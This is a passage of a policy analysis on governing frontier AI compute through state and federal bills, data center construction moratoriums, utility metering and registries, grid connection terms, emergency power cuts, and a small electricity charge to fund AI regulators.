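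Limits can also move work abroad. Bornstein and Bedi call this "AI leakage" and give it as their reason for giving allowances away instead of selling them. Limits on buildings are the most prone to it. When Singapore paused new data centers, companies built in Johor instead. A limit on a company could cover its chips wherever they were, so the company could not avoid it by moving a data center from California to Texas. But neither state nor federal law can easily reach a foreign lab with no American business.

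### Bills and construction pauses

SB 27 is part of a larger California package, and the legislature will not begin serious work on it until January 4, 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. A companion bill, AB 1, would lower the state's threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25 and strengthen enforcement, but would not cap compute. The package also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). Mowshowitz supports SB 27 despite the risk that officials would implement it badly, and writes that such a bill would have been too extreme for serious debate a year earlier.

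U.S. Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and give the government emergency power to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would leave states free to pass stricter laws.

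A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September would go further, permanently banning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and creating a Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). At about the same time, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act.

Pauses on data center construction have made more progress than limits on compute, and most of that progress has been in states and towns. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year halt on permits for new large data centers (French (2026), in *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). Governor Kathy Hochul then imposed the first statewide pause by executive order in July. According to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*, a bill with strict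 rules for data centers was headed to her desk in December, and legislators complained that the existing pause was too weak.

Elsewhere, pauses are local or still only proposed. At least 18 Colorado municipalities have stopped construction, and state legislators are drafting a moratorium on the largest sites while also considering tax incentives (Focal News, *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session*, 2026). Virginia lawmakers proposed moratoriums in October (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers*, 2026). In Washington State, Governor Bob Ferguson supports stricter regulation, while environmental justice advocates want a construction moratorium (Sundberg, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*, 2026).

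Legislators have also become less eager to attract data centers. Bernard (2026), who tracks bills for an environmental justice group, found in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that about 11 percent of the bills in the 2026 sessions would introduce or increase incentives, compared with 32 percent in an earlier collection. Bernard attributes the change to complaints about the environment and quality of life and to a wider backlash against AI.

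A national pause would stop companies from avoiding a state's limits by building in another state, but it had little support in Congress in the summer of 2026. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reports that a House committee was preparing to vote on energy legislation for data centers and that a moratorium was not under consideration.

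## Metering, connection terms and the power to cut supply

Legislatures have found it easier to pause the construction of data centers than to cap the compute inside them. Supplying electricity and water gives officials other powers over sites that already exist or are waiting to connect. Utilities meter each customer's use, set terms for connection, and can cut off supply in an emergency. These powers do not work through the price, so they are not weakened by electricity being a small part of an AI company's costs.

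### What operators have to report

The European Union's reporting duty applies to data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for roughly 500 H100s, so it covers any site that could matter for frontier training. Operators report their electricity and water use, their share of renewable energy and the waste heat they reuse, but the public sees only totals. The AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. If the officials who enforce the Act could see the reports for individual sites, they could check the two sets of figures against each other.

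The United States has no such national rule. Legislators in Virginia, New Jersey and California passed bills requiring data centers to report their water use, but governors vetoed all three, according to ITIF. Illinois requires annual reports on energy and water, though ITIF thinks high thresholds and low penalties limit their effect. In 2025 Minnesota became the first state to require a formal water permit for large data centers, with a stricter review where water is scarce.

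ITIF wants every data center above 1 megawatt to report each year, and large ones each quarter. The reports would cover water withdrawn and consumed, peak-day use and cooling type. Developers would also have to state the expected demand of the finished site. ITIF would not let companies withhold these figures under blanket confidentiality claims. It does not want to slow AI, so its support suggests that disclosure would meet less resistance than a tax or a cap.

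Water figures would indicate little about computing, since Google uses almost ten times as much water per kilowatt-hour as Amazon. Electricity figures are more useful, and PJM will soon collect some through a registry of large customers. FERC approved the registry in October 2026 but rejected most of the accompanying plan, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*. The registry covers customers with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at one site, and sometimes counts affiliated sites within a mile of each other as one. Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* lists what PJM will record, including each site's location, opening date, peak demand, planned growth and backup generators. State regulators and FERC will see the individual entries, but the public will see only totals.

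The threshold suits a grid operator better than an AI regulator. An H100 can perform just under 10^15 operations a second, so a 49-megawatt site full of them could perform 10^26 operations, the scale of a recent frontier training run, in about 26 days at full speed. Real training is slower, but a company could still finish within a few months at a site too small for the registry.

A federal register of large computing sites may follow. In July 2026 FERC told the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the grid, to address "computational loads". National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026) explains that the term covers demand from servers, storage and networking equipment. In October NERC asked FERC to approve two new categories for its compliance registry, one for the owners of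 these loads and one for their operators. NERC is concerned about grid disturbances like the one in July 2024, when about 1,500 megawatts of data centers in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid at almost the same moment after a fault on a power line. The registry would also give the government the names of the companies that own and run many of the country's largest computing sites.

### What a meter reveals

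A site's electricity use puts an upper limit on its computing. On H100s, 10^26 operations take about 28 million chip-hours at full speed, or 31 gigawatt-hours of electricity including cooling. If a company's sites used only 20 gigawatt-hours over six months, it cannot have completed a run of that size on H100s in that period. The limit is loose unless the regulator also knows which chips are installed, because at the rate Epoch AI estimates energy efficiency is improving, chips three years newer would need only about 11 gigawatt-hours for the same run.

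The pattern of electricity use also hints at what a data center is computing. A large training run draws fairly steady power for weeks, while demand from customers rises and falls over the day. *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (Zhou and Cavraro, 2026), which simulates three Californian data centers, assumes that customer demand at its daily peak is 1.6 times its lowest level. A load that stayed flat for six weeks and then fell sharply might therefore be a training run. But operators can also flatten the load by filling quiet hours with experiments and data processing, and a company could do so deliberately to hide what it is running.

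A regulator could use meter readings to decide where to send inspectors and to catch a company that had badly understated its compute. But the readings do not show what the chips are computing, and one meter may serve a cloud site with thousands of customers. The regulator would have to test a model to learn what it can do.

Outsiders can estimate a site's size without a meter. Epoch AI counts the cooling fans in satellite images and measures their diameter, which indicates how much heat the equipment can remove and therefore how much power the site can use. This gives an estimate of capacity, and the site may be running at half of it. Exhaust can reveal that a site generates its own power, but it is a less reliable guide to size, since two estimates for xAI's turbines differ by a factor of four.

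### What utilities can demand before connecting a site

In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider rules for connecting large customers to the transmission system. FERC had historically avoided regulating these connections. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to show that their existing terms for large customers were fair or propose new ones. It asked them to address how they study connection requests, who pays for new lines, how they treat on-site generation, and what service they offer to customers that can cut their use.

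The grid operators replied in November. PJM proposed studying new power plants and new large customers together in a one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). Other operators focused on flexible demand, transparent costs and rules for customers that bring their own capacity.

Texas had already passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025. The law applies to new customers of 75 megawatts or more, who must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state, and tell the utility about their backup generators. Like the FERC orders, it deals with the grid and its costs, and it does not require customers to disclose anything about the models they will train.

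A grid operator's power to refuse a customer is uncertain, even on reliability grounds. PJM's market monitor asked FERC to confirm that PJM could turn away large customers it could not serve reliably. FERC denied the complaint in March 2026. According to RTO Insider, FERC found that the monitor had not shown that PJM would break any rule without this power, but called the issues very important.

### Whether a utility commission could add AI safety conditions

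If a state wanted every new data center to certify that the AI developers using it complied with the state's AI law, a good time to ask would be just before connection. Pandey and colleagues' estimate implies that each month of delay costs a 100-megawatt site about $90 million, so the company would accept almost any condition it could meet quickly.

A state utility commission probably could not impose this condition on its own authority. Commissions have the powers that legislatures give them, which mostly concern rates, reliability and adequate service, and utilities generally must serve customers in their area without unfair discrimination. A commission could justify collateral or a curtailment agreement by citing the cost or risk to other customers, but it would struggle to explain how a dangerous model made electricity less reliable or more expensive.

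The Supreme Court considered a similar question in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), after civil rights groups asked FERC's predecessor to ban job discrimination by the utilities it regulated. The Court held that the words "public interest" in the agency's statutes did not let it pursue the general welfare, and that it could consider discrimination only where it affected the rates customers paid. The same reasoning would probably stop FERC from requiring AI safety tests. According to ITIF, FERC does not seem to treat even water use as part of its job.

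A state legislature could explicitly give its commission the power. FERC said in its June orders that they leave retail terms to the states, which would help defend such a law. But according to the law firm White & Case, the Department of Energy has argued that connecting data centers directly to interstate transmission calls for minimum federal terms. If FERC eventually set all the terms for those connections, the states could lose their influence over the largest sites. Congress could also override state conditions in a federal AI law.

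A utility's customer is often a landlord or cloud provider that rents computing space to an AI lab, so the law would also have to make that customer impose the condition on its tenants. Utility engineers cannot judge whether a model is safe, so an AI agency would have to issue the certificate, and the utility would only check that the site had one. The law would have to say whether the utility should cut off the power if the agency later withdrew the certificate.

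### Laws that let grid operators cut supply

Senate Bill 6 gives ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, some power to cut off large customers. Customers connected after 2025 must let their utility reduce their supply when the grid is so short of power that ERCOT has to order blackouts. Before ordering blackouts, ERCOT can tell large sites with backup generators to run them or reduce their use.

PJM proposed something similar in its *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026), dated July 27. From June 2027, new customers of 50 megawatts or more would have faced supply cuts if they had not brought enough new generating capacity to cover their needs. PJM had dropped a mandatory version from its draft by June, and the PJM Governors Collaborative (2026), which represents the region's governors, urged it to restore the rule.

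Under the plan that FERC rejected, PJM would have responded to a shortage by first running all available power plants and calling on customers who respond to prices. It would then have cut some exports and other interruptible deliveries. If reserves were still too low, it would have cut the data centers without their own capacity before turning to other customers who are paid to reduce their use. The data centers could have received payment, at no more than half the rate that PJM charges suppliers who fail to deliver. SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) reports that the rejection leaves the issue largely to the states.

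These rules are for emergencies that last hours. To reduce a data center's annual compute by a quarter, a utility would have to switch it off for 2,190 hours a year, or about 91 days. Cuts that last only hours would probably speed up the growth of compute by making room on the grid for more data centers, and good scarcity pricing could do the same.

### What happened when operators cut a cluster's power

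Engineers have tested how well AI computing clusters can follow instructions to reduce their power use. In the first trial, on 256 chips in Phoenix, software held the cluster's power 25 percent below normal for three hours during peak grid demand. Zhou and Cavraro report that in a later trial in London, a cluster cut its demand by up to 40 percent and followed requests lasting up to ten hours.

Operators can cut power use mainly by pausing jobs that save their progress regularly or by limiting the power each chip draws, which slows it down. In Zhou and Cavraro's model, a chip in a training run draws 1,045 watts, including its share of the server. Limiting the chips enough to cut the site's power by 25 percent would slow training by about a third. Three hours of this would set training back by about one hour, and 50 hours a year would reduce the year's computing by about 0.2 percent.

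The trials show that the controls work, but a commercial site may be willing to slow much less of its work. Zhou and Cavraro cite an analysis of records from 155,410 chips in which the work eligible for cuts used only about 6 percent of site power on average. Because chip time is worth so much more than electricity, the operator in their own model never postpones training to save on power.

If a utility forces the cut, the operator still chooses which work to sacrifice. Pyltsov and Zeng (2026), in *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute*, simulated three 25-megawatt data centers that answer requests to a language model, and limited one to 10 megawatts for six hours. At the busiest hour, the three sites together still served all requests from AI agents and 97 percent of those from chatbot users, but only 76 percent of offline work, which nobody was waiting for. The simulation covers a small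 test grid and leaves out training, but a lab in a race would presumably protect its frontier training run in the same way.

### Backup generators and emergency stops

On-site generators weaken a power cut further. PJM's proposal concerned the electricity a data center takes from the transmission system, so a site could have complied by starting its backup generators and keeping every chip running. Texas law expressly allows this. On July 14, 2026, the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) order let PJM direct backup generators to run as a last resort in an emergency. This is sensible for the grid, which only needs data centers to draw less power from it, but it means that a data center can obey every instruction without reducing its computing.

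A site that makes all its own power has no grid connection to cut. To stop a site that burns gas, a government would have to close its gas supply, and a site that runs on solar panels and batteries has no gas supply either.

An AI regulator might still want to cut power as a last resort if a company ignored an order to shut down a dangerous model. The SAFE AI Act outline would let the government issue such an order, and a utility could help enforce it. But copies of the model could run elsewhere, and the cut would also stop any hospital or bank whose software ran in the same building. Ordering the company or its cloud provider to stop the model would be more precise, as long as they obeyed. A power cut is more useful against a training run, which usually depends on thousands of chips in one place. But the company could resume from its last saved copy once the power returned, so the utility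 would have to keep the site disconnected, including from its generators, until the dispute was over.

### A small charge to pay for AI regulators

Electricity bills could also pay for oversight. Faivre and Cen point out that AI laws depend on monitoring, audits and technical staff, which governments often lack the money for. In the 2026 fiscal year, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for the federal government. The institute asked for $73 million for 2027.

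A very small charge could raise more than that. American data centers used about 190 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, 4.7 percent of the country's total. A charge of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour would have raised about $190 million, 2.6 times the institute's 2027 request. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, the revenue would pay for more than 600 of them. The hypothetical 100-megawatt data center would owe $876,000 a year, and the price of an H100-hour would rise by about a tenth of a cent. At an elasticity of -1, the charge would delay the growth of compute by about six hours.

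A charge this small would have no real effect on AI companies' plans, so it avoids most of the objections to a tax meant to slow them. It would not justify moving a data center or buying turbines. It would also be easier to pass in the United States, where tax bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But Faivre and Cen warn that the money may go elsewhere unless the law reserves it for oversight. Virginia's electricity tax, for instance, helps lower health insurance costs.

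The charge would also fall on data centers that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax to fund regulators could instead apply to whatever creates the need for oversight, such as the compute used for frontier training, though that is harder to measure than electricity.

The bigger danger, as with Virginia's tax, is that part of the government would come to depend on the industry's growth, in this case the regulator itself. Zhou and Cavraro cite a forecast that data centers will use between 9.5 and 15.3 percent of American electricity in 2030. Even if the national total did not grow, a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour would then raise between $390 million and $630 million a year. A regulator that held the industry at its 2024 size would give up at least $200 million a year, more than its original budget. Its staff might never consciously weigh this, but its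 leaders would have to defend the loss whenever they proposed a strict limit.

Congress could avoid most of this problem by fixing the total and letting the rate vary. The tobacco fees that Faivre and Cen cite as a precedent work roughly this way. The law sets the total at $712 million a year, and the Food and Drug Administration divides it among companies largely by market share. If AI regulators received a fixed $190 million and data centers doubled their electricity use, the rate would fall to a twentieth of a cent and the regulators would gain nothing. But they would have to oversee an industry twice as large on the same budget, and would have to ask Congress for more money while the companies lobbied against it.
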